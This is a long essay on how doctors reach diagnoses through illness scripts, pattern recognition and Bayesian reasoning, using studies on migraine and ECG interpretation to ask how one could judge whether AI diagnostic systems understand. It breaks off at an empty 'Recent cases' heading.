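# How doctors diagnose, and what that implies for judging whether an AI system understands

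## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Medical diagnosis means inferring which disease a patient has from what the patient reports and what examination and tests find. Psychologists have studied how physicians do this since the 1970s, at first by watching doctors and students think aloud as they worked through simulated patients. They hoped to find a way of reasoning unique to experts that medical schools could teach. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) reports that students and experts instead followed the same general method, forming a few hypotheses early and then gathering information to test them, but the experts had better hypotheses. Researchers have since looked for the difference in what experienced doctors know and how they store it, and much of what they have found looks statistical: remembered disease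 patterns, resemblance to earlier patients, and the weighing of one sign against another.

*Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) describes an imaginary but ordinary consultation. A young woman walks into a physician's office clutching the left side of her head and says that the headache "started slowly". The physician thinks of migraine at once, because he has read about and treated many people with migraine and this patient fits. He has not traced the pain to any nerve or blood vessel.

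Most people would call that expertise, but many of them would call it mere pattern matching if a computer program went from the same few facts to the same word. The double standard has some basis. The physician could probably explain, if pressed, what goes wrong in the body during a migraine, and he would think again if the patient turned out to have a fever. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% of which lost accuracy on data from outside sources. Such losses often show that a model relied on scanner artifacts or embedded metadata instead of signs of disease. But these objections concern what the physician can do besides matching, or which features the program matched on, so they don't settle whether matching itself is a poor way to know something.

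### Illness scripts

An illness script is a stored outline of a disease that covers who tends to get it, what goes wrong in the body, and how it shows itself. The standard names for these parts are *enabling conditions*, *fault* and *consequences*. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* describes the enabling conditions as the factors that determine how likely the disease is.

A detailed migraine script might contain the following facts, taken from a review by Hjelholt, Tei and colleagues (2025), *Dopamine and prolactin in migraine*. Sex and age stand out among the enabling conditions. Migraine affects about 30% of women between 30 and 50, three to four times the rate in men. The fault lies in the trigeminovascular system, the nerve fibres that supply the membranes around the brain and their blood vessels. In laboratory models, these fibres release signalling molecules when activated,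 which widen the vessels and promote inflammation. With repeated stimulation, nerve cells further along the pathway overreact, even to harmless stimuli. The consequences are recurrent attacks of moderate to severe, pulsating, one-sided pain that last 4 to 72 hours, often with nausea and a dislike of light and sound.

A physician doesn't need all of this to think "migraine". Experts' scripts contain rather little about the fault, and it takes experiments to find out what happens to the physiology they once learned. Scripts also differ between doctors, because where doctors trained and the local mix of diseases determine which patients they have seen.

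Once the migraine script is active, the physician expects severe, pulsating pain and sensitivity to light. If he finds them, he may assume that sleep relieves the headache and never ask. This saves time, but it can also lead to mistakes. ICHD-3, the current international classification of headache disorders, requires at least five attacks for a diagnosis of migraine without aura (the kind with no preceding neurological symptoms), because one or a few attacks can be hard to distinguish from a similar headache with another cause. A patient with fewer attacks who otherwise qualifies has "probable migraine". The young woman has so far described only one headache, so the physician has formed a good hypothesis in seconds, but it is still a hypothesis.

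### Two ways of reaching a diagnosis

Pattern recognition means reaching a diagnosis by quickly matching the case to a stored disease pattern or to a particular past patient (an *exemplar*), without deliberate step-by-step inference. Schmidt and Mamede cite experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images in 200 milliseconds, which is too short for such inference. Their accuracy was around 70%, so they also made many errors.

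Deliberate analysis is the slower method. The doctor lists the candidate diseases, works out what to expect from each, and looks for a finding that distinguishes them. This need not involve physiology. A doctor who adds up risk factors on a printed form, for example, is reasoning deliberately but relying on statistics.

Many writers assign the two routes to two mental systems, one fast and automatic, the other slow and under conscious control. The argument to come does not require that theory. Schmidt and Mamede report substantial evidence that physicians use both modes to different degrees, depending on how complex or troublesome a case seems. Intuition can also raise the doubt that prompts analysis, so it does more than propose diagnoses for analysis to check. In the headache example, as Lubarsky and colleagues continue it, an unexpected fever automatically brings to mind a second script,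 that of a brain abscess (a pocket of infection in the brain). The physician weighs the two diseases with further questions and tests only after this.

Researchers also disagree about whether diagnostic errors come from the mental shortcuts of fast thinking or from gaps in knowledge. Courses that teach doctors how to reason, or to watch for their own biases, have had little or no effect on diagnostic performance wherever researchers have measured it. Teaching the features that distinguish similar-looking diseases has worked better, which favours the knowledge explanation.

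### Bayes' theorem in odds form

To judge whether a doctor or a machine has weighed the evidence well, one needs a standard for what the evidence supports. Probability theory supplies it. A *cue* is any observable item that shifts the probability of a diagnosis, such as a symptom, a test result or the patient's age. The *base rate*, or prior, is the probability of the disease among the patients being seen, before this patient's cues come in. The *likelihood ratio* of a cue is how many times more probable the cue is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. For a disease $D$ and a cue $c$, Bayes' theorem then reads:

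$$\frac{P(D \mid c)}{P(\text{not } D \mid c)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(c \mid D)}{P(c \mid \text{not } D)}$$

In words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. (To derive it, write the ordinary theorem once for $D$ and once for not-$D$, and divide. The overall probability of the cue cancels.)

One-sided pain is an example of a cue that makes migraine more likely. *Evaluation and Treatment of the Adult Patient With Migraine* (2002) reproduces figures from a meta-analysis by G. W. Smetana, in which 65% of migraine patients had one-sided pain, compared with 18% of patients with tension-type headache, the common dull kind. The published likelihood ratio is 3.7. For the base rate, Ebell (2006), in *Diagnosis of Migraine Headache*, proposes 33% as a reasonable estimate for patients who see a primary-care doctor about a headache. A probability of 33% is odds of about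 1 to 2, or 0.5. Multiplying by 3.7 gives odds of about 1.85, so one-sided pain raises the probability of migraine from 33% to about 65% (1.85 / 2.85).

The same one-sided pain gives a different probability of migraine in a different clinic. Ebell notes that in diagnostic studies of patients with possible migraine, 75% had it. The prior odds there are 3, so one-sided pain raises the odds to about 11, a 92% probability of migraine. Both answers are correct, because the two clinics start from different prior odds.

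The ratio of 3.7 compares migraine only with tension-type headache, so the calculation treats every headache that isn't migraine as tension-type and can't help identify a brain abscess. The ratio is also probably somewhat too high, as *Evaluation and Treatment of the Adult Patient With Migraine* acknowledges, because symptoms such as one-sided pain were among the criteria used to classify patients as having migraine. Multiplying in further cues also requires assuming that the cues are independent of one another within each group of patients.

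The physician in the example presumably didn't do this arithmetic. The theorem determines what the answer should be, but not how a mind or a machine reaches it. A good script could give nearly the same answer without any numbers, because its enabling conditions contain information about base rates and its consequences indicate which cues to expect.

### When the cases change

Moving from one waiting room to another is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a reasoner learned from and the cases it now meets. An *environment* is one setting that produces cases in its own way, such as a hospital, a scanner type or a year. Cases are *out-of-distribution* if they come from a different population or process than the training cases. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines a shift as a change in the joint distribution $P(X, Y)$, where $X$ stands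 for the cues and $Y$ for the disease, and sorts shifts by which part of that distribution changes.

**Changed base rates.** Here $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$, the way each disease looks, stays the same. This happens in an outbreak, or when patients are referred from general practice to a headache clinic. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that learned in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In a hospital where 20% have it, the model may put the risk too low. It can still rank patients correctly by risk, but its *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, gets worse. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that anyone who knows the new base rate can fix this simply by keeping the old description of how the disease looks and putting the new prior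 into Bayes' rule, as in the headache calculation.

**Changed patients.** $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of disease given the cues, stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, to whom the same diagnostic logic applies. According to Castro and colleagues, a sound rule carries over directly if the training cases covered the range of patients it is now used on. The rule is not guaranteed to work outside that range.

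**A changed relation between cue and disease.** Guan and colleagues define this shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, but a new base rate changes that too, as the headache figures show. When diseases produce the cues, it is cleaner to define the shift as a change in $P(X \mid Y)$, as *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) does. For example, according to ICHD-3, migraine pain is more often on both sides of the head in children and adolescents than in adults, and their attacks may last as little as two hours. A physician who learned migraine from adults and moves to a children's clinic has a script that is wrong in places, and adjusting the base rate will not fix it. Castro and colleagues hold that nobody can correct for this kind of shift without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed.

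The children's clinic also shows that the kinds of change can occur together, because the patients got younger and the relation between cue and disease changed with their age. Another standard example is harder to classify. After 2020, certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray that doctors might once have labelled bacterial pneumonia could instead mean COVID-19. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* classifies this as a changed relation, but it could equally be called a change in base rate, since the base rate of COVID-19 rose from zero to a large one.

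Hospitals have to work out for themselves which of these problems they are facing. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from an AI system that warns of sepsis, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* lists distribution shift as a possible cause, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. Sometimes the shift has little to do with illness. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) examined records of more than 40,000 patients at one American hospital from 2008 to 2019, together with models that predicted death in hospital. The data fell into two periods, before and after the hospital adopted a new edition of the international disease codes, and the switch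 was associated with worse predictions.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that performs well on test cases from the same distribution as the training cases but fails on out-of-distribution tests, where the intended rule would have worked. Its toy example is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

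At least three rules fit the training pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule the system was using. A high score on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence about which rule a system has learned.

The network also could not have worked out from the pictures that it was meant to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues write that which solution is the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on where it was meant to work, so anyone who calls it one has to say first what it was for. For example, a headache rule that misses migraine in children because it relies on one-sided pain is a shortcut if its makers offered it for patients of all ages, but not if they offered it for adults only.

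Animals can also succeed at a task by using a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze, which surprised researchers because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were telling the colours apart by the smell of the paint. Morgan's Canon, a long-standing rule in comparative psychology, is that an animal's behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental process when a lower one is enough. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend crediting machines with a high-level ability only if a shortcut cannot adequately explain the result.

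The advice is sound, and it applies to physicians too. Suppose nearly every young woman with a one-sided headache in some practice has migraine. A doctor who diagnoses migraine from those two facts alone will build the same excellent record as a colleague with a full script. But when such a patient also has a fever, the first doctor will still diagnose migraine, while the colleague will recognize that the fever doesn't fit.

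### The question and the cases

What separates sound statistical reasoning from a brittle shortcut, when both rely on regularities learned from past cases? If a quick match can be part of a doctor's understanding, then relying on statistics does not by itself rule out understanding in a machine. A particular machine may still lack it, and the record of the radiology algorithms suggests that many do.

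Eight cases bear on the question. Four mainly concern human diagnosis: the knowledge of physiology that experts use when their illness scripts are not enough, an experiment in which resemblance to a past patient misled doctors, a computer program that applied Bayes' theorem to abdominal pain and was later used in other hospitals, and the way physicians handle probabilities and test for heart attacks. The other four concern machines: chest X-ray models that relied on signs of the hospital instead of the lung, a model that rated asthma as protective, language models tested on altered exam questions, and language models tested on complete diagnostic work-ups. These cases offer more evidence than a good score on familiar patients, because somebody changed a cue, moved the reasoner to a new environment, or examined the rule it used. They also include some conspicuous errors by physicians, which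 guards against comparing doctors at their best with machines at their worst.

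## Illness scripts, and the physiology experts keep in reserve

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University in Canada began observing doctors and medical students with simulated patients. The Michigan State researchers asked participants to think aloud during the consultation, while the McMaster researchers videotaped it, then played the tape back and asked participants what they had been thinking (Norman, 2005, *Research in clinical reasoning*).

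Both research groups found that students and experts alike formed hypotheses within minutes and then tested them, which psychologists call the hypothetico-deductive method. Because students used this method too, it could not explain expertise.

The Michigan State group also compared outstanding physicians with average ones, and its results appeared in *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978). According to *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1996), the group found that the outstanding physicians did not seek more information, form their first hypothesis sooner, consider more hypotheses or uncover more of the critical findings.

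The experts' better early hypotheses, however, mattered a great deal. In a 1982 study of general practitioners by Barrows, Norman and others, physicians who had the correct diagnosis among their first hypotheses almost always settled on it. When it was not among them, they missed it in about six cases out of seven. Part of that difference may reflect how hard the cases were, since in a hard case both the first guess and the final diagnosis are likely to be wrong. Even so, doctors seem to do much of the work of diagnosis before they start deliberately testing their hypotheses.

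Success on one problem was also a poor guide to success on the next. Norman gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squared, these correlations mean that performance on one case accounted for only 1% to 9% of the variation in performance on another. Elstein called this *content specificity*. A single case is a very short test, so chance alone would keep the correlations well below 1, but strong general diagnostic skill would probably have made them higher. Norman concludes that examiners should use many short problems instead of scrutinizing a doctor's reasoning on a few. The same point affects how large a test of an AI system has to be.

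If everyone used the same method and results depended on the problem, differences in performance had to come from what the doctors knew. Following work on chess, researchers first tried to measure how much experts remembered. A chess expert who looks at a typical mid-game position for five seconds can usually put about 80% of the pieces back in place. This result mostly failed to carry over to medicine, where experienced doctors often recalled less of a written case than advanced students did. Norman argues that a chess player has to keep track of every piece, whereas a doctor gains little by remembering every detail about a patient. By the 1990s most researchers were asking what kinds of knowledge experts have and how they organize it.

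### From mechanisms to remembered patients

The most influential account is Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen's *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise* (1990). In their theory, students first learn causal mechanisms and have to reason from these because they lack clinical experience. Experienced doctors rely instead on illness scripts and on their memories of individual patients, which help them diagnose similar ones.

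In *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) propose that doctors' knowledge of physiology becomes *encapsulated*, meaning that repeated use packs a long chain of causal steps into one higher-level concept, which the doctor can then use without going through the steps. Their example is acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the inner lining of the heart. Fourth-year students explaining a written case tried to account for almost every finding, often down to basic physiological mechanisms. Specialists in internal medicine wrote about sepsis, a leaking valve and embolisms (material that travels in the blood and blocks a vessel), terms that each stand for several steps of the longer explanation. They did not mention bacteria, inflammation or how the infection settles on the aortic valve.

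A doctor can still unpack an encapsulated concept, so encapsulation differs from forgetting. Norman compares encapsulation to knowing 14 × 14 by heart, which saves a person from applying the rules of multiplication. Schmidt and Boshuizen describe the older knowledge as layers of sediment that doctors keep in memory and use again when a script fails. If they are right, the physician who thought of migraine within seconds still has an account of the disease in reserve.

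The theory also predicts that physicians use enabling conditions, such as age, occupation and earlier illnesses, better as they gain experience. Hobus and colleagues tested this in 1987 by briefly showing family physicians 32 cases, each with a patient's chart, a photograph and the main complaint. Experienced physicians correctly diagnosed almost 40% of cases, and inexperienced ones 27%. In a follow-up experiment that Custers and colleagues summarize, adding the background information to the complaint raised accuracy by about 75% among experienced physicians and about 37% among recent graduates.

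Much of this background knowledge is statistical. Schmidt and Boshuizen point out that being a man over 40 doesn't cause heart attacks, although such men have more of them. Doctors also seem to learn this knowledge from seeing patients. In *The role of illness scripts in the development of medical diagnostic expertise*, Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1998) asked participants to describe diseases. Those who had seen more patients with a disease mentioned more of its enabling conditions. Participants with more expertise included less physiology in their descriptions.

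### What experts leave unsaid

Think-aloud studies provided the first evidence that experts seldom reason from physiology. Patel and Groen found in 1986 that experts explained cases more coherently than relative novices and drew more inferences from the data, but cited less basic science. In *On The Application of Medical Basic-Science Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning* (1988), Boshuizen, Schmidt and Coughlin gave four people a case of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, on a series of typed cards. The novice and the less advanced of two intermediate students used basic science freely, while the one expert, a family physician with four years of experience, hardly mentioned it.

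Doctors might not mention physiology because their knowledge of it has decayed, because it is intact but unused, or because it is encapsulated in the clinical concepts they do use. *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning* (Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1992) tried to distinguish these three explanations. Twenty people, from second-year students to physicians, thought aloud about the pancreatitis case and then explained the physiology behind it. Experts gave the richest explanations, which rules out decay. The researchers then counted how many concepts each person's explanation shared with what they had said while diagnosing. The overlap was 14.9% among novices and 56.2% among experts, which Boshuizen and Schmidt took as evidence of encapsulation.

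That inference rests on only five experts, and it has another weakness. An expert who says "sepsis" while diagnosing and again while explaining adds to the overlap, even if they used no physiology while diagnosing. The later explanation shows what the expert knows, but they may not have used that knowledge to reach the diagnosis.

Thinking aloud has a more general limit. Boshuizen and colleagues cite an assumption from Ericsson and Simon, who developed the method, that people don't voice knowledge they have compiled into an automatic routine. If that is right, an expert's silence about physiology doesn't show whether the expert had no use for it or relied on it at every step.

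Schmidt and Boshuizen describe an experiment that measured memory instead of relying on what people say about their reasoning. Students and internists first spent either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes recalling what they knew about endocarditis, then had 30 seconds to study a case of it. The students remembered more of the case after the longer warm-up, while the internists remembered the same amount either way. Apparently the students needed time to call up detailed physiology before they could make sense of the case, and the internists did not. This is good evidence that experts do not work through the physiology in detail, but it leaves open whether a condensed version of it helps them.

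### One body of knowledge or two

Patel and her colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the think-aloud studies. In a 1988 paper they described basic science and clinical knowledge as "two separate domains with their own individual structures". Monajemi (2014), in *The role of biomedical knowledge in clinical reasoning*, summarizes their view as saying that the two are separate worlds, not completely compatible, each with its own way of reasoning. On this view, students use physiology because they have little else, and later come to rely on clinical knowledge, which does not incorporate the physiology.

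The two views have moved closer together. Patel later accepted that physiology may help a doctor make sense of the cues when a case is uncertain. Boshuizen and colleagues noticed that even their novices used some script knowledge before they had learned all the relevant science. They concluded that students learn the two kinds of knowledge separately at first and integrate them later, so scripts do not develop from physiology alone. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether physiology contributes anything when an expert diagnoses an ordinary patient.

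The 2007 review *How expertise develops in medicine* found that most studies fit encapsulation but that the role of biomedical knowledge was still in dispute. One reason is that the favourable results often have another explanation. For example, Rikers, Loyens and Schmidt (2004) found that family doctors judged related terms faster and more accurately than students, and did best on encapsulated concepts. But Woods, Neville and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *The Value of Basic Science in Clinical Diagnosis* that the study defined encapsulated concepts so broadly that a restatement of the diagnosis counted as one. When a follow-up study separated biomedical words from clinical ones, the experts were better at both.

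Norman warns that experts probably know more of everything in their field, so almost any kind of medical knowledge will correlate with diagnostic skill. In 2005, De Bruin and colleagues tried to address this problem with a statistical model of how the kinds of knowledge relate to each other. The best-fitting model ran from basic science through clinical knowledge to accurate diagnosis, as encapsulation would suggest. For experts, though, the links were only moderate, between 0.31 and 0.43. Woods and colleagues find that puzzling, since the links should be strongest in experts if physiology contributes to their skill. They also note that the data were correlational, and that nobody had chosen the science questions to match the cases.

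### Teaching the mechanism

A more direct test is to teach some people the physiology, withhold it from others, and compare their diagnoses. Woods, Brooks and Norman (2005) did this in *The value of basic science in clinical diagnosis* with 36 psychology undergraduates who knew little medicine. All of them learned about four kinds of nerve and muscle disorder. One group learned how each disorder produces its symptoms, and the other learned the probability of each symptom in each disorder. Immediately afterwards the two groups diagnosed written cases equally well. A week later the group that had learned mechanisms still got 52% right, while the group that had learned probabilities had fallen to 43%.

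In the 2006 experiment, 58 first- and second-year medical students each learned four real diagnoses, either all from neurology or all from rheumatology. Everyone read the same list of symptoms for each disease. One group's text also described the relevant anatomy and physiology and explained how they led to the symptoms. The other group's text instead added a similar amount of information that was no use for diagnosis, such as prognosis. After 15 to 20 minutes of study, both groups diagnosed about 70% of the test cases correctly. A week later, on new cases and without further study, the group that had read the explanations scored 62% and the other group scored 51%.

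The mechanism group made better use of the symptoms, although it did not remember more of them. When Woods and colleagues tested memory for the symptoms directly, the groups did almost equally well after a week, at 77% and 76%. This counts against the obvious explanation, that a mechanism helps people reconstruct symptoms they have forgotten. For instance, a student who remembers that a typical stroke interrupts nerve pathways that normally restrain the reflexes can work out that the reflexes will be overactive. Woods and colleagues suggest instead that knowing the cause makes the symptoms form a coherent whole, so that a student gives more weight to those that fit. They admit that this explanation is not well understood.

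These are the clearest results in favour of physiology, because the researchers controlled who learned it. They do not show how experts reason, because the participants learned everything they knew about the diseases from one short lesson. The cases after a week were new patients with the same four diseases, so the experiments tested how well knowledge lasts but barely tested whether it extends to unusual patients.

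When tested right after learning, students taught probabilities diagnosed as well as students taught mechanisms, so these results don't show that statistical knowledge is inferior in itself. In an earlier experiment by Elieson and Papa, which Norman describes, students who learned numerical probabilities scored about 70%, against 58% for students who learned the same features with words such as "usually". The trouble with probabilities seems to be that people find them hard to remember. A computer can store them indefinitely, so this advantage of learning mechanisms might not apply to a machine.

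### The hard kidney cases

If physiology is a reserve, it should matter most when no illness script fits the case. Norman and colleagues tested this in 1994 by giving very difficult kidney cases to nephrologists (kidney specialists) and to less experienced doctors. In a reversal of the usual pattern, the specialists used far more basic science in their explanations than the less experienced doctors did, and they were much more successful.

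The result fits the idea of a reserve well, but physiology may be unusually useful in this speciality. Kidney specialists have to untangle complicated relations among laboratory values, and theirs is one of the few fields where experts remember more of a patient's data than novices do. No one assigned the specialists to use physiology, and they also knew more kidney diseases and had seen more kidney patients, either of which could explain part of their success. Measuring how much the physiology contributed would require varying it separately, as Woods and colleagues did with beginners.

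Doctors can also run out of scripts when a case comes from outside their speciality. Schmidt and Boshuizen cite work by Patel, Arocha and Groen in which specialists gave more physiological explanations outside their own field than inside it. Within a single field, physicians who did more research and saw fewer patients also gave more of these explanations. But Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, concluded that experts process cases inside and outside their field in essentially the same way, using encapsulated concepts in both. So experts sometimes go back to physiology, but an unfamiliar case does not reliably make them do so.

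### Noticing that a case does not fit

A doctor has to notice that the script has failed before falling back on physiology. According to *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, the choice of strategy depends partly on how difficult the case seems. A doctor will therefore start with the wrong strategy when a hard case looks easy. Norman wrote in 2005 that how an expert recognizes that a problem does not fit the mould was a "clearly unanswered question".

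The experiment by Custers and colleagues comes closest to observing that moment. They tested 30 sixth-year medical students and 30 family physicians who had practiced for almost 12 years on average. The experimenter named a disease, and the participant then read a case on a screen, one statement at a time, and estimated the probability that the patient had that disease. Some patients had a typical background or typical symptoms, some had atypical ones, and some had a different disease from the one named.

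| Background and symptoms | Probability given by students | Probability given by physicians | Students' reading time per word | Physicians' reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both typical | 73% | 80% | 230 ms | 190 ms |
| Atypical background only | 62% | 60% | 240 ms | 221 ms |
| Atypical symptoms only | 53% | 57% | 253 ms | 224 ms |
| Both atypical | 41% | 41% | 268 ms | 232 ms |
| Contradictory | 12% | 8% | 246 ms | 218 ms |

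The researchers had expected physicians to pay more attention than students to the patient's background, and the probability estimates modestly support this. A typical background raised the physicians' estimates by about 18 percentage points on average and the students' by about 12. Reading times for whole cases showed no such difference between the groups, although the physicians were especially fast when everything was typical.

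In the contradictory cases, participants slowed to 278 milliseconds per word at the beginning, then sped up to 203 once they reached the symptoms. They had apparently rejected the disease by then and saw no need to puzzle over the rest. Cases that were merely atypical took longest, because they did not fit the script but did not clearly contradict it either.

Students handled the contradictory cases much as the physicians did, so spotting a gross mismatch does not seem to require long experience. The task was also easier than clinical work, because participants were given a disease and asked whether it fit. In a clinic, doctors have to question a diagnosis they have just thought of themselves, and a misleading case is more likely to be slightly odd than flatly contradictory.

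Later work adds little on this. Kumar, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reasoning by Expert Clinicians*, gave a questionnaire to 17 internists whose colleagues regarded them as excellent diagnosticians and to 19 others at the same university. Of four elements of diagnostic reasoning, only the search for and selection of illness scripts differed significantly (p = 0.029). With four comparisons and so few doctors, that difference could easily be chance. The questionnaire also recorded only how doctors believe they think. *Syndromes and patterns*, a 2022 essay, discusses the problem from the viewpoint of a doctor in a practice where most new rashes are eczema. The doctor sometimes suspects that a rash is something else, and the essay's tentative explanation is that one or more symptoms do not fit with the rest and a faint doubt persists.

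Doctors can also fail to act on such a doubt. When Patel, Arocha and Groen asked cardiologists, psychiatrists and surgeons to explain cases inside and outside their fields, the specialists interpreted each case through the part they found familiar. They sometimes reasoned backwards from a hypothesis to explain the rest, and sometimes ignored it. A physician who ignored the fever in the headache example could mistake a brain abscess for a migraine, even if he knew the physiology well.

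## The banker's electrocardiogram: when a past patient misleads

Doctors keep memories of individual patients alongside their scripts, and these memories can mislead as well as help. Norman and his colleagues drew on psychological research into everyday categories such as "dog" and "chair" to propose that doctors retrieve a similar past case without being aware of it. If they are right, a doctor may think of an old patient's diagnosis because a new patient resembles the old one in some way that has nothing to do with disease.

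In *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) tried to produce that error. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. They had 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) study ECGs, each with a short description of the patient and the correct diagnosis. The participants then read new ECGs, which the researchers had chosen because each could plausibly show either of two conditions.

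In one example, half the residents learned to recognize a heart attack in the front wall of the heart from the electrocardiogram of a 55-year-old banker, and the other half from that of an 80-year-old woman. Later, all of them saw the electrocardiogram of a 55-year-old banker with left bundle branch block, a fault in the pathway that carries the heartbeat's signal to the left side of the heart. Across such cases, residents diagnosed correctly 46% of the time when the patient's description did not match that of a misleading earlier patient, and 23% when it did.

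Age affects the risk of heart disease, so the description gave some information. But both halves of the group read the same tracing with the same description, so the banker's age can't explain the difference between them. Only the remembered patient differed. The residents' accuracy, expressed as odds, fell from about 0.85 to 0.30, a factor of almost 3. If the share of correct answers is treated as a probability, resemblance to the earlier banker counted against the right diagnosis nearly as heavily as one-sided pain counts in favour of migraine, when it should have had a likelihood ratio of 1.

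This is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' strict sense. On the learning cases, a resident could have been right every time by giving the diagnosis of whichever patient the description matched. That rule failed on the test cases, while the intended rule, reading the tracing, still worked. The researchers had changed which disease was paired with the banker, but not how each disease affects an ECG.

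Unlike the network that sorted stars and moons by position alone, the residents were probably still looking at what mattered, since they got nearly a quarter of the matched tracings right. They also picked up the misleading association from a single example. Because the tracings were ambiguous, the experiment measured what influences a close decision, and it doesn't show that remembering the banker would make anyone misread an obvious heart attack.

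Norman infers that the residents could not critically examine what they were doing, since the details that swayed them had no diagnostic value. If he is right, asking a doctor to explain the diagnosis would not reveal the error, because the doctor would talk about the tracing.

### When resemblance helps

Earlier experiments on skin disease had shown that the same mechanism can improve diagnosis. Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, found that even when people learned diagnostic rules, the particular examples used to teach the rules strongly affected their later accuracy. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, then showed residents and general practitioners a series of skin disorders and tested them on new cases. The doctors did better on cases that resembled one they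 had already seen.

An earlier case that looked similar helped more than a dissimilar case of the same disease, which suggests that the benefit didn't come only from being reminded of the disease's name. The participants also chose from a list that always contained the right answer, so nobody had to remember the name. The benefit remained after two weeks. Norman puts the gain in accuracy from a similar earlier case at about 40% for residents and 28% to 44% for students.

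Two rashes often look alike because the same disease caused both, whereas two bankers resemble each other because they do the same job. A doctor may use the same mental process to compare patients in both cases, but whether it helps depends on how the similarity relates to the illness.

Even visual resemblance can mislead, because different skin diseases can look alike. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that expert dermatologists still made a significant share of their errors on slides that residents found relatively easy. This would make sense if experts sometimes confuse a patient with a similar one from the past. It would be harder to explain if expertise consisted of mastering complicated rules, since experts should then fail mainly on hard slides.

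Resemblance to past cases may also help when a patient is unusual. In a small study, Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that 12 students who had not begun clinical training did better when they relied on similarity to earlier cases, especially for atypical skin disorders. Residents did better when they analysed the features instead.

### A misleading history

A patient's description usually contains more useful information than a job title. In a companion study, *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation* (1999), Hatala, Norman and Brooks gave the same 10 ECGs to 30 final-year medical students, 15 residents in internal medicine and 15 university cardiologists. Each ECG came with a brief history suggesting the correct diagnosis, one suggesting the most plausible alternative, or no history.

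A correct history improved accuracy by 4% to 12%, depending on the level of training. A misleading one reduced it by 5% among cardiologists, 25% among residents and 19% among students.

Doctors should still consider the patient's history. If a tracing fits two conditions equally well, its likelihood ratio between them is 1, and only the prior odds can separate them. The history helps set those odds. If it makes one condition 80% probable, a perfect reasoner will choose that condition and be wrong for one such patient in five. A doctor misled by the history may therefore have reasoned well, unlike one misled by the banker's occupation.

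Whether using patient histories improves accuracy on average depends on how often they mislead. If a correct history adds $g$ to accuracy and a misleading one subtracts $l$, using histories helps as long as the share that mislead is below $g/(g+l)$. With the smallest gain in the study, 4%, that limit is about 14% for the residents, who lost 25%, and about 44% for the cardiologists, who lost 5%. The researchers chose which histories would be correct and which misleading, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real ones mislead.

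In a larger study, *The effect of clinical history on accuracy of electrocardiograph interpretation*, Cruz, Edwards and colleagues (2012) tested 132 emergency department doctors at four Sydney hospitals on 30 ECGs. Compared with no history, a correct one raised scores by 42% and a misleading one lowered them by 34%. On those figures, doctors would do better without histories only if more than half of the histories were misleading. Cruz and colleagues also cite a systematic review in which clinical information improved the reading of radiology and pathology tests. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, a short case description helped both students and residents, though the overall improvement was small.

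The cardiologists' resistance to misleading histories is less certain. In Sydney, senior doctors read more ECGs correctly than junior ones (65% against 42%), but a misleading history hurt both groups to a similar degree. Most of those senior doctors were still training as specialists, which may explain why their results differed from the cardiologists'. The earlier result also comes from only 15 cardiologists.

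In the companion study, the history affected which features people reported seeing on the tracing, which does suggest a flaw in how they used it. In Bayes' theorem, the history belongs in the prior odds and the tracing supplies the likelihood ratio. If a doctor sees signs of a heart attack because the history led them to expect one, and then treats those signs as independent confirmation, they have counted the history twice. But Cruz and colleagues point out that a history can also direct attention to a faint abnormality that is really there. One proposed safeguard is to read the test first without the history and then again with it.

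### Recent cases

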